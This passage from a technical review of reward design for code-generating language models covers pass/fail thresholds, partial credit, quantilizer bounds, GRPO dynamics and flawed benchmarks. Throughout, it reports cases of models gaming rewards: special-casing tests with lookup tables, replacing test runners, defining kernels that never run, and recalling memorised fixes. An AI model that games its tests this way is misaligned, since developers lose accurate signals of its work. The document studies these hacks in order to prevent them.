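Li and colleagues therefore checked high scores. They repeated the measurement of any speed-up above 3×, or more than twice the previous record, on a second processor and required the two results to agree to within 10%. This catches hardware glitches, but a trick with parallel streams would presumably work on the second processor too. To guard against such tricks, they made the timer wait for all streams and, whenever the reward jumped, had another model examine the code alongside similar known hacks. A developer can combine these checks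 with a cap by recording the raw speed-up for inspection and using only the capped value for training.

A cap also has no effect on hacks that score below it. Liu and colleagues examined AutoTriton, an earlier model whose training rewarded correctness and ignored speed. About 10% of its kernels on the simplest tasks were still hacks, such as kernels that the program defined but never called. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues recorded which kernels ran and marked a program as wrong if none did.

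### Tiers based on input size

Replacing raw speed-up with tiers helped in *CUDA Agent*. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) tested whether tiers also improve on a plain pass/fail reward. They used contest problems, where a brute-force program can pass tests with short inputs but run out of time on long ones. They trained a separate policy with each of six pass/fail rewards, always from the same starting model. The loosest reward required a program to pass only the tests with inputs shorter than about 100 characters. The next four raised the limit tenfold each time, up to a million characters, and the strictest required a program to pass every test.

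They then tested all the policies on the full tests of LiveCodeBench. The table shows how a 32-billion-parameter model failed on the hard problems after training with a loose or a strict reward. The results are averages over three runs.

| Tests used in the reward | Ran out of time or memory | Wrong answer or crash |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs up to 1,000 characters | 17.3% | 37.5% |
| All tests | 8.7% | 49.0% |

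Over the whole benchmark, the two policies solved almost the same share of problems, 61.7% and 61.6%. The stricter reward had mostly replaced slow programs with wrong ones. The other policies fell along the same trade-off curve between the two kinds of failure. Some slow programs might also have been wrong, so the researchers reran them with 100 times the time limit and had a language model judge those that still failed. This reclassified 5% to 32% of the slow programs as wrong, but the trade-off remained.

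The result is a rare direct measurement of correctness and efficiency competing in code. They competed only near the limit of a model's ability, on hard problems for the 32-billion-parameter model and already on medium ones for the 7-billion-parameter model. This is what we would expect if a model had a fixed amount of effort to divide between the two, since easy problems would leave enough for both.

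Zheng and her or his co-authors next replaced pass/fail with tiers.

A program earned 0 if it failed a test with a very short input, 1/6 if it passed all tests of up to 100 characters, 2/6 for up to 1,000, and so on to 1 for passing everything. A brute-force solution that works up to 10,000 characters would earn 3/6. A continuous version of the reward rose with the logarithm of the shortest input on which the program failed. Both versions fell on the same trade-off curve as the pass/fail rewards, though the continuous one did slightly worse, and the tiered version did not raise the final solve rate.

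Zheng and colleagues explain this by showing that the tiered reward is the average of the six pass/fail rewards. Under a KL penalty, the best policy for an average of rewards is the geometric mean of the best policies for each one, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The brute-force solution passes three of the six thresholds, so its probability grows by a factor of exp(0.5/β), which on a logarithmic scale is halfway between no change and the full exp(1/β). The tiers therefore blend the same six policies and add no information about why a program failed. The researchers offer this as intuition rather than proof, because their training used no KL penalty and a geometric mean need not lie on the curve.

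To test the idea, they gave the model its own failed programs during training, with a summary of the test results, and asked for a new solution. This reduced both kinds of failure for the 32-billion-parameter model and raised its solve rate on the whole benchmark to 62.6%, compared with 61.2% for a run that put the same effort into plain retries. The gains were smaller and less consistent in other settings.

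The results of the two experiments with tiers don't contradict each other. Tiers remove much of the distortion in raw speed-up, which has outliers and depends heavily on how easy a task is. A pass/fail reward has no outliers to remove, so dividing it into steps changed little.

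## What a pass threshold guarantees, and what it does not

A pass/fail reward is the same for every program that passes its tests, so making a passing program faster or shorter does not increase the reward. Developers can also turn graded metrics into thresholds, for example by requiring a speed-up of at least 1.5 or at most five analyzer warnings. Like a cap, a threshold does not reward a model for sacrificing readability to score beyond it. Under one further condition, a threshold also limits how much training can increase unmeasured harms.

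### The selection bound

The condition is that training removes the failing programs and changes nothing else, so that the policy writes the passing programs in the same proportions as the reference model did. Let p be the reference model's pass rate on a task. A passing program with probability p0(x) then has probability p0(x)/p, and a failing one has probability zero. Let h(x) be any kind of harm, such as the hours a colleague will lose when she has to change the program. It can be zero but not negative. The average harm after training is

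Σ over passing programs of (p0(x)/p)·h(x) ≤ (1/p)·Σ over all programs of p0(x)·h(x)

The right-hand side is at least as large because it also includes the harm in failing programs. The average harm therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/p. This bound doesn't depend on what h measures, so it also covers harms nobody has thought of. Every program the new policy writes is exactly 1/p times as likely as before, so the drift is ln(1/p) nats.

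| Original pass rate p | Largest increase in harm | Drift in nats | A fault found in 0.5% of programs can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.69 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 5 times | 1.61 | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 4.61 | 50% |

In the date-parser example, p is 0.2 and special-casing rises from 2% to 10%. The increase is the full factor of five because every lookup table passes.

The bound is of little use for common faults. If 56 of the 100 date programs lack a clear structure, the bound is 280%, which rules out nothing. It is most informative about faults that the reference model rarely produces, which probably include tampering with tests.

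A developer also has to apply the bound to each task separately. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and 50% of programs pass on the easy tasks but only 1% on the hard ones. The average pass rate of 25.5% gives a factor of about 4, but a hack that appears only on the hard tasks can become 100 times as common.

### Quantilizers

The bound comes from Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her proposal, the *quantilizer*, which ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted *base distribution*, such as the actions a human might take. Taylor showed that the expected cost of picking from the top 10% is at most 10 times that of sampling from the base distribution, and at most 100 times for the top 1%.

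She also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better. If a strategy made some action more than 1/q times as likely, harm that came only from that action would exceed the limit. The best strategy therefore makes the highest-ranked actions the full 1/q times as likely, as a quantilizer does.

Restricting the reference model to passing programs amounts to quantilizing with q equal to p, the fraction of its programs that pass. The designer of a quantilizer chooses q, and so limits in advance how much more common any harm can become. When a developer chooses a test instead, that limit depends on how hard each task is. On a task where 1% of programs pass, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 would return a passing program only 5% of the time, but it would make no harm more than five times as common.

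Quantilizing is a precise version of *satisficing*, which means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. MIRI mentions the objection that a plain satisficer, which only has to reach a minimum, might do so by building a second agent that maximizes. Similarly, a program can pass its tests by replacing the test runner, and a pass threshold doesn't exclude this. Quantilizing protects against such programs through its base distribution, in which they are rare.

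*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a critical online essay, doubts that this helps much when the base distribution is itself a language model. It argues that stronger selection makes the output more capable only by moving it away from what the model would ordinarily write, which also weakens the guarantee. A reply to the essay says this trade-off matters less than the risk that the base distribution was never safe. This seems right for code, because if the reference model writes a security hole in 10% of its programs, a limit of five times that rate still allows holes in half of them.

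Repeated selection also weakens the guarantee. Suppose an agent makes ten edits in a row, and each must pass a check that half of the candidate edits would pass. If the total harm is the sum of each edit's harm, selection can still at most double the expected harm. But a particular sequence of edits can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely, which matters if the damage comes from the combination of edits.

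### Why training may end up elsewhere

The selection bound describes only one of the many policies that pass every time. Without a KL penalty, the course of training determines which of them results.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. In this example, a policy stores one adjustable number for each program design and converts these numbers into probabilities with a softmax function. Training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate. Each number then changes in proportion to the design's probability times its advantage, because training has twice as many chances to reinforce a design that the policy writes twice as often. The lookup table is a single design that starts with a probability of 2%, and 80 failing designs start with 1% each. The table shows the policy when its pass rate reaches 90%.

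| How the policy got there | Correct | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the original mixture | 81% | 9% |
| Gradient training, one correct design at 18% | 90% | 0.3% |
| Gradient training, 18 correct designs at 1% each | 6% | 84% |

In the last row, the lookup table starts out twice as common as any single correct design, so training reinforces it twice as often and its lead widens. Its final share is far above the 10% that the selection bound would allow, although the reward and the starting shares were the same in all three rows. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would change the speed of this process but, with large groups, not its path.

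Training a real model adjusts weights that all its programs share, so reinforcing one correct parser also makes similar ones more likely. The 18 correct designs would then behave more like a single design, and the outcome should be less extreme. Still, a task usually has many correct solutions, and a hack may have only one form.

GRPO adds a further problem with rare passes. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that, for a pass/fail reward and a group in which a fraction p of the programs pass, the advantages are

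passing program: √((1 − p)/p)

failing program: −√(p/(1 − p))

If one program in a group of 16 passes, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, and each failing program's is −0.26. If half the group passes, the advantages are +1 and −1. Suppose a task can be passed only with a hack, and the reference model writes a working one once in 1,000 attempts. Among 1,000 groups of 16 programs, about 16 will contain the hack, and it will nearly always be the only pass in its group, with an advantage of 3.9. In the other groups every program fails and every advantage is zero, so those groups do not counteract the updates toward the hack.

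Bay and Yearick showed that the group's update scales with the standard deviation of the rewards, so it is less lopsided than you would expect from one program's advantage. If one program out of sixteen passes through a hack, it moves the policy about half as strongly as eight passes would, given the same contrast between passing and failing programs.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that repeated GRPO training with pass/fail rewards and a KL penalty converges to a success rate above the reference model's. Success here means earning the reward, so a lookup table that passes the tests also counts.

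### Quotas and school targets

Economists have studied thresholds mainly as sales quotas and school targets. A threshold rewards only crossing it, so a salesperson one order short of a bonus gains a lot from the next order, while a colleague who has already met the quota, or has no chance of meeting it, gains nothing. *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (Oyer, 1998) found that manufacturers' sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year and lower at the beginning than in the middle, beyond what the ordinary business cycle would explain. This is consistent with salespeople and executives timing their effort and their customers' purchases to meet annual targets.

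When a code model is rewarded only if its program passes every test, the reward jumps at the threshold. A date parser that passes nine of ten tests earns nothing, but adding a special case for the tenth earns the full reward. The model's incentive to cheat is therefore strongest when its program is nearly right.

Quota bonuses can also protect work they don't reward. Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013), in *Bonuses Versus Commissions*, studied a drug company that replaced quota bonuses with commissions in 458 sales territories. Under the new plan, salespeople earned a percentage of every sale above a somewhat lower quota. Sales per person rose by about 24%. But visits to doctors, which the company valued although they brought no immediate sales, fell from an average of 10.08 to 7.93.

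The difference was greatest after salespeople had met their quota. Their visits to doctors then rose from 8.02 to 12.98 under the bonus plan but fell from 8.50 to 6.86 under commissions, because each further sale still earned them money. Under the bonus plan, however, salespeople who were far from the quota or already past it appeared to delay orders until the next quarter. All territories changed plans at the same time, so there was no control group, but a pay threshold did seem to let salespeople put more effort into work that earned them nothing.

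A model probably would not use this freedom in the same way. The salespeople had a reason to visit doctors because the company required a minimum number of visits and penalized territories that fell short. A model that has passed its tests has no leftover time to put into clearer code, so any clarity has to come from its existing habits.

School targets show what happens where a change in score doesn't change the reward. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) examined two Chicago reforms that judged schools by how many pupils reached a set proficiency level. Reading and math scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for the weakest. They found only mixed evidence of gains for the strongest pupils. They also quote a press report in which a teacher describes being told to cross off the children who would never pass and those who would pass anyway.

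GRPO similarly gets no gradient from a task when all the programs in a group pass or all of them fail. With a pass rate of 20%, this happens in 41% of groups of four but only 3% of groups of sixteen. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a run with groups of four in which 69% of the logged groups gave no gradient. Its remedy is to give every pass +1 and every failure −1, without comparing programs within the group. On a task that every program passes, this reinforces whichever programs the policy happened to write, so the mixture of passing programs can drift by chance.

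### Fixed pay and the threat of dismissal

Many employees have a fixed salary and keep their jobs unless their work is clearly unsatisfactory. *Low-Powered Incentives and the Motivation of Critical Workers* (Ritter and L. Taylor, 2004) models this arrangement. A manager forms an impression x = performance + noise and dismisses the worker if x falls below a threshold. The job pays more than the worker could get elsewhere, so she wants to keep it. Because the manager's impression may be wrong, the worker performs above the threshold to leave a margin.

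In the simplest version, where workers are identical, the firm's best policy leads to efficient performance, meaning that the burden on the worker of doing a little more would equal the value of the output it adds. More noise doesn't lower performance, but it forces the firm to pay a higher wage. So a threshold doesn't necessarily produce work that barely meets the minimum.

A fixed and reliable test suite gives the policy no incentive to fix errors that the tests miss. A developer can create that incentive by drawing the tests at random from a large pool each time. A date parser that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes ten random tests about 90% of the time, but passes 100 only about 37% of the time. The policy can then still earn more reward by removing rare errors, even if most of its programs already pass.

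The margin covers only qualities the judge can detect. Ritter and Taylor have in mind a manager's overall impression, which includes qualities such as politeness and cooperativeness that are hard to write into a contract. An orchestra can keep a violinist on a fixed salary because a conductor hears everything she plays. A test suite checks only whether outputs are right, so randomizing the tests makes programs more robust but doesn't protect their readability. A threshold on an experienced reviewer's overall judgement would be closer to Ritter and Taylor's model.

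### Where to set the bar

Ritter and Taylor also consider workers who find the job harder on some days than on others, while the firm has to choose one threshold for all days. If a single poor performance can ruin the product, as in an orchestra, the firm should raise the worst performances first. Surprisingly, in their model this means dismissing fewer people. A lower threshold makes extra effort worthwhile on bad days, when a worker facing a very high one would probably fail however hard she tried.

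Training has the same problem with hard tasks, where a strict test suite leaves almost no passing programs to learn from. A stricter threshold also lowers the pass rate p, which weakens the selection bound. Whether it leads to better programs depends on what the new requirement excludes. Suppose the developer adds date strings that the model can't see, and both lookup tables fail on them. The pass rate falls from 20% to 18% and the bound's factor rises from 5 to 5.6, but every passing program is now correct.

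Suppose she requires a very fast parser instead. Both lookup tables meet this standard, but only 2 of the 18 correct parsers do. Lookup tables then make up half of the passing programs instead of a tenth. A stricter requirement reduces the share of hacks only if correct programs are more likely than hacks to meet it.

### What faulty tests do to the threshold

A test can also set the wrong standard for passing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of that benchmark, which has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code, and its solution must pass all of the tests, which it cannot see. OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

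In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for a change to Pylint import a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution fails if it gives that function any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

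Such tests lower the pass rate by rejecting good programs. The few programs that pass may do so because the model has seen the answer before. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, and linked it to a particular release of the software. A reward based on these tests would reinforce recalling the original fix over solving the problem.

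OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Both found overly strict tests as well as tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered the latter the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests.

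When incomplete solutions pass, p rises, so the selection bound looks stronger while the passing programs get worse. Copied solutions also pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

Both benchmarks are meant for evaluating models, not training them, and the 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. But developers who build training tasks from the same kind of project history will probably run into the same faults. OpenAI points out that the original programmers wrote their tests to check one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do.

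A very low pass rate is therefore a warning, because the tests are more likely to be faulty and the bound allows the greatest increase in harm. A developer who sets aside every task with a pass rate below 5% keeps the bound's factor at 20 or less. She also loses the hardest tasks whose tests are sound, unless someone checks the tests by hand and puts those tasks back.

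## Experiments comparing pass/fail with partial credit

If a developer sets aside the tasks that her model almost never passes, the model can't learn from them. Partial credit lets her keep these tasks, because it can rank programs even if none of them passes every test. But she loses the protection of the selection bound, which assumes that training removes failing programs. A pass-rate reward can make some failing programs more common, including unfinished hacks.

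Suppose the policy writes four date parsers, and none of them passes all ten tests. The table shows their GRPO advantages under each reward.

| Program | Tests passed | Advantage, pass/fail | Advantage, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes at once | 0 | 0 | −1.36 |
| Right design, one faulty line | 3 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Handles most notations | 7 | 0 | +0.64 |
| Lookup table with one wrong entry | 9 | 0 | +1.22 |

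This group gives GRPO no learning signal under pass/fail, but using the pass rate as the reward makes GRPO reinforce the lookup table most strongly and discourage the parser that needs only one repair.

### Why DeepCoder's developers refused partial credit

In *DeepCoder* (2025), Luo, Tan and colleagues trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on about 24,000 programming problems. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the sampled tests and 0 otherwise. The model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 53.0% to 60.6%, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at its low setting. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, the developers avoided partial rewards because these could lead to reward hacking. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* reports that they wanted to prevent the model from printing memorized answers to public tests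 or handling simple edge cases without solving the main problem.

This reasoning is sound for incomplete hacks, like the lookup table with one wrong entry, but a complete table still earns the full reward.

DeepCoder's developers also created good conditions for a pass/fail reward. They kept only problems whose official solution passed all the tests and, according to the model's documentation, Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, filtered part of the data by difficulty before training. They started from a model that already solved about half of the benchmark. DeepCoder's success shows that pass/fail training can work well, but not that partial credit would have worked worse.

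### A controlled comparison

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the reward and kept the other training settings fixed. They trained three models on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and a collection of LeetCode exercises. Each run had no KL penalty and consisted of 768 updates, each using 64 problems with 16 programs per problem. They trained all three models with GRPO and one of them also with RLOO, which compares each program's reward with the average reward of the other programs in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation.

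The table shows the results on 403 problems kept out of training. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@16 is the share that it solves at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, pass/fail | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, pass/fail | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
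| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With a single attempt, the choice of reward made little difference except for Qwen3-4B, which did 2.2 points better with pass/fail. Over 16 attempts, pass/fail was ahead in all four rows, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Each of these gaps is only seven to nine problems and could be chance, although all four favor pass/fail. If the gap is real, it matters most to developers who use best-of-n, who need at least one sample to be right.

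The first model also learned to solve nearly the same problems under both rewards. After GRPO training, the two versions had the same outcome on 97% of the training problems and 94% of the test problems. Of the 23 test problems on which they differed, the pass/fail version solved 15 and the pass-rate version solved 8. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a fifth of the time.

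Under GRPO, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training, but the lead disappeared later. Under RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the differences between partly correct programs while complete solutions are still rare.

They then tried two ways of improving partial credit on the first model. Giving harder tests more weight gave 40.4% on a single attempt and 55.3% over 16 attempts. Using the pass rate for the first 256 updates and pass/fail for the rest gave 40.6% and 57.8%. Neither result is clearly different from plain pass/fail. Zheng and colleagues had similarly found that tiers based on input size did not raise the final solve rate.

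All these figures measure whether programs pass their tests. Li and colleagues did not measure readability, robustness beyond the tests or ease of change, so the experiment cannot show which reward harms these qualities less. They also did not count how many final programs special-cased their tests.

### Why a denser signal did not help

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that the pass rate adds little information because tests for the same problem tend to pass or fail together. Leaving aside groups in which every program had the same reward, 77.5% of groups had at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs had a pass rate between 0 and 1.

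They next tested whether the updates moved the model towards correct programs. They took an early version of the model and 392 tasks on which none of its 16 programs passed every test. For each task, they obtained a correct solution from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. They then made one small update using the group's advantages and measured

change = ln(new probability of the correct solution) − ln(old probability)

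The model never trained on the correct solution, which served only as a reference point. With pass/fail rewards, the change in its probability is exactly zero because every advantage is zero. With the pass rate as the reward, the change was close to zero for most tasks. When the researchers added a reworded copy of the correct solution to the group, the probability of the original rose noticeably more under both rewards.

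This test can miss an improvement, because most problems have several correct solutions and an update might make one of them more likely without affecting the likelihood of the reference solution. The test also covers only a single update, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that many updates together may behave differently.

To find out why the changes were so small, they repeated the calculation for each program separately. In many groups, reinforcing or discouraging some programs made the correct solution more likely, while doing so for others made it less likely, so the effects largely cancelled out.

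In one of their examples, the task is to compute a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the other entries of a given matrix, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program multiplied all the entries into one huge integer and divided by each entry in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, so it had a high advantage. Another program took a more promising approach, but a logical error gave it a lower pass rate. The update reinforced the brute-force program and discouraged the one that was closer to a real solution.

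To see how common this was, Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failing program with the correct one and classify its error. They called a program *helpful* if it was close to the correct solution and probably easy to repair, and *harmful* if it used a different algorithm, was too slow, or relied on guesswork or special-casing. Of the 392 tasks, 318 had both kinds, and on 116 of these the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. On 225 of the 392 tasks (57%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage.

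The 57% figure depends heavily on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 could see each program's pass rate, which may have influenced it, and the figure fell to 42% when the researchers hid the pass rate. With GPT-5.4 as the judge and the original instructions, it was 23%. Across all the combinations they tried, it ranged from 21.5% to 57.5%, so the conflict is common in such tasks, but its exact frequency is uncertain.

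The conflict explains why partial credit failed to help on the tasks where it should have helped most. It also partly supports DeepCoder's developers, because Li and colleagues counted special-casing among the harmful errors.

### Partial credit that favours rarely passed tests

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, are more favourable to partial credit, although they too found that the plain pass rate did worse than pass/fail on most benchmarks. They blame the large number of easy tests. They drew their training problems from the TACO collection, and for 53% of the problems in it, more than nine tenths of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the model's programs passed each of them before training. A program can then earn an above-average reward by passing a few more easy tests than other programs do, without making progress on the hard ones.

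Their method, VeRPO, gives each test its own weight. Let ρ be the share of the sampled programs that pass a test, and let N(ρ) be a smoothed count of the tests with a similar ρ. Apart from a tiny constant, the weight is

w = exp(−2ρ) / N(ρ)

The numerator gives more weight to tests that few programs pass. Dividing by N(ρ) keeps a large set of similar tests from dominating. In one of the paper's examples, a problem has 100 easy tests with ρ = 0.95 and 10 hard ones with ρ = 0.20. Each easy test has a weight of 0.0015 and each hard one 0.067.

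| Program | Easy tests passed | Hard tests passed | Pass rate | Reward without dividing by N(ρ) | VeRPO's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 0.82 | 13.5 | 0.14 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 0.50 | 10.9 | 0.41 |

Program A scores higher than B on the pass rate, and still does if hard tests simply count for more. B scores higher only with VeRPO's full weights. B isn't obviously the better program, since it fails half of the easy tests, but it does at least solve some cases that most other programs cannot.

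These weights also change the incentive to cheat. In this example, special-casing one hard test would earn about 45 times as much as special-casing an easy one. A model can exploit this only if it can see or guess the test inputs.

VeRPO adds a pass/fail reward for the complete solution. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 problems, with ten samples per problem and no KL penalty. In the runs below, the model had up to four attempts at each problem and got test feedback after each one. The table shows the share of problems solved.

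| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail with GRPO | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Pass rate alone | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's test weights alone | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| VeRPO's pass/fail part alone | 30.6% | 34.7% |
| VeRPO in full | 33.1% | 40.4% |

On the Codeforces problems, VeRPO beat GRPO by 8.8 points. Partial credit, with its test weights, added 5.7 of those points. Without partial credit, VeRPO was still 3.1 points ahead, which must be due to chance or to other differences between the methods, such as VeRPO's higher reward for solving a problem in fewer attempts.

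The benefit was also much smaller when the model had only one attempt. VeRPO then beat GRPO by an average of 1.3 points across all the benchmarks, compared with 3.1 points for four attempts. Partial credit may be more useful over several attempts because it can distinguish a revision that fixed something from one that made the program worse. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026), which also trains models to revise their programs, uses the plain pass rate on hidden tests and shows the model one failing public test after each attempt.

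### Small models that rarely pass anything

The case for partial credit looks strongest where a model almost never passes. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on problems where a program must read its input and print exactly the right output. In their earlier tests of larger models, about a quarter of the failures were programs that printed nothing. Some of these had calculated a value and lacked only a print statement, but a pass/fail reward gives such a program the same score as one with a syntax error.

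They therefore rewarded progress in stages. A program earned 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything. The remaining 0.4 depended on the fraction of tests it passed. This score made up 60% of the total reward, and the other 40% came from Bandit, a tool that looks for security problems in Python code.

Under this scheme, a harmless program that prints a single zero and passes no tests earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 out of 1. That may help a model that cannot yet write a working program, but it leaves little reward for solving the problem.

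Sijwali and Saha's pilot test had only 20 problems. The supervised model, trained on example solutions, wrote syntactically valid code for 45% of the problems. Two runs with the PPO algorithm lowered this to 15% and 25%. A third run trained one of those PPO models further, using partial credit, and reached 60%. It was also the only one to pass any test, on one problem. They left a controlled comparison with a pass/fail reward for later work.

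In the pilot, Bandit found no problems in any of the programs, but a cruder pattern search that was not part of the reward flagged more problems in the 60% run than before. This is a small warning about unmeasured quality, though Sijwali and Saha attribute it to longer and more varied programs setting off simplistic rules.

Their follow-up, *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models* (2026), is a work in progress that uses 100 test problems. PPO with a pass/fail reward did worse than the supervised baseline. When the reward began as pass/fail and then switched to partial credit, the model produced valid syntax 63% of the time and passed at least one test on 9% of the problems.

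However, a run that used partial credit from the beginning reached only 27% valid syntax, well below the 45% of the supervised model in the pilot. The gain may therefore come more from the order of the two rewards, or from a second phase of training, than from partial credit itself.

### Why the results differ

The experimental results are more consistent than the conclusions drawn from them. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that the plain pass rate gives no reliable improvement over pass/fail, but they disagree on whether better weights would help. Li and colleagues sorted tests into three difficulty levels based on the results of three models, including the starting model, and then kept the weights fixed. VeRPO recalculates difficulty from the current policy's own programs and corrects for the number of similar tests. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, weighting by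 difficulty without this correction did worse than VeRPO on every benchmark.

The starting model matters at least as much. At a pass rate of 20%, nearly every group of 16 contains a passing program for a pass/fail reward to reinforce. At 1%, only 15% of groups do, and at 0.1%, fewer than 2% do. Models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and some training in reasoning pass many contest problems often enough to learn from a pass/fail reward. A 1.3-billion-parameter model that often fails to write valid Python may need a reward for smaller steps.

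The experiments also use different algorithms. Li and colleagues restrict their conclusion to methods such as GRPO and RLOO, which compare a program's reward with those of others from the same group. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, so a pass-rate reward might affect it differently. Nobody has trained the same small model on the same tasks with both kinds of algorithm and both rewards, so it is hard to separate the effect of PPO from the effect of model size.

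The choice of measure may also have biased the results. Sijwali and Saha counted programs with valid syntax and programs that pass at least one test, and their partial credit directly rewards both. Li and colleagues counted programs that pass every test, which is what pass/fail rewards. Only Li and colleagues' measure is close to what a developer who needs working code wants.

### When the intended reward cannot vary

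Partial credit may also help when the reward includes something the developer did not intend. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments with a deliberately planted flaw. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to write short texts that followed rules such as "exactly five sentences" and "no commas". Part of the reward went to any text containing the word "silver". The prompt did not mention this bonus, and the word had nothing to do with the tasks.

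The researchers then changed how they scored the rules and counted the training steps until half of the texts contained the word.

| How the rules counted | Score on the rules during training | Steps until half the texts had the word |
|---|---|---|
| All rules or nothing | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
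| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the rules were impossible to satisfy together, and almost as fast when they were trivial. In both cases, every text in a group gets the same score on the rules: 0 when they are impossible and 1 when they are trivial. Subtracting the group's mean removes that score, so only the bonus for the word can distinguish one text from another.

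GRPO's division by the standard deviation then magnifies even a small bonus, as it did for the style check worth 0.01. Suppose the word is worth 0.1 of the total reward and appears in one text out of 16. It raises that text's advantage by about 4.1 if all 16 texts score the same on the rules, but by only about 0.55 if those scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. Without the division, the word's effect would not be magnified, but when all the texts score the same on the rules, the word would still be the only source of differences in reward.

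A model is therefore as exposed to side rewards when it can never reach a threshold as when it always passes it. Averages do better only while the score can still rise. This may be why the average over all rules, which rose almost to its maximum, delayed the word less than the average over seven rules did.

Prime Intellect then added a rule against using the letter "v", which no text containing "silver" can satisfy. The word spread faster, because the new rule also made a good score harder to reach honestly. An instruction not to write about metals also sped up the spread. The word took over at step 41 instead of 64, and in a model with 3 billion parameters it took over at step 53 instead of 66.

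For code, these results matter most when the reward has several parts, such as tests plus a style score. If a task is too hard for any program to pass the tests, the model can learn only from the style score. The results matter less when the tests are the whole reward, because a failing program then has no other source of reward. A check that a hack cannot pass would also work better in a pass/fail suite than it did here, where a text that broke the rule against "v" lost only part of its reward.

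The experiment is also very small. It used short prose, one tiny model and 100 training steps, and the differences between the middle rows of the table could easily be due to chance. The gap between 38 and 77 steps is more convincing, and its direction is what we would expect from how advantages are calculated.

### How rare a hack can be

In a separate set of runs, Prime Intellect asked the same model for a story about an ancient forest, with no other rules, and rewarded a different word in each run.

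| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% and was still rising when training stopped at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe, and that rarity only delays it. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because every word in the table appeared at least occasionally before training. The three lowest percentages are very rough, since they would fit one, two and three stories out of 640.

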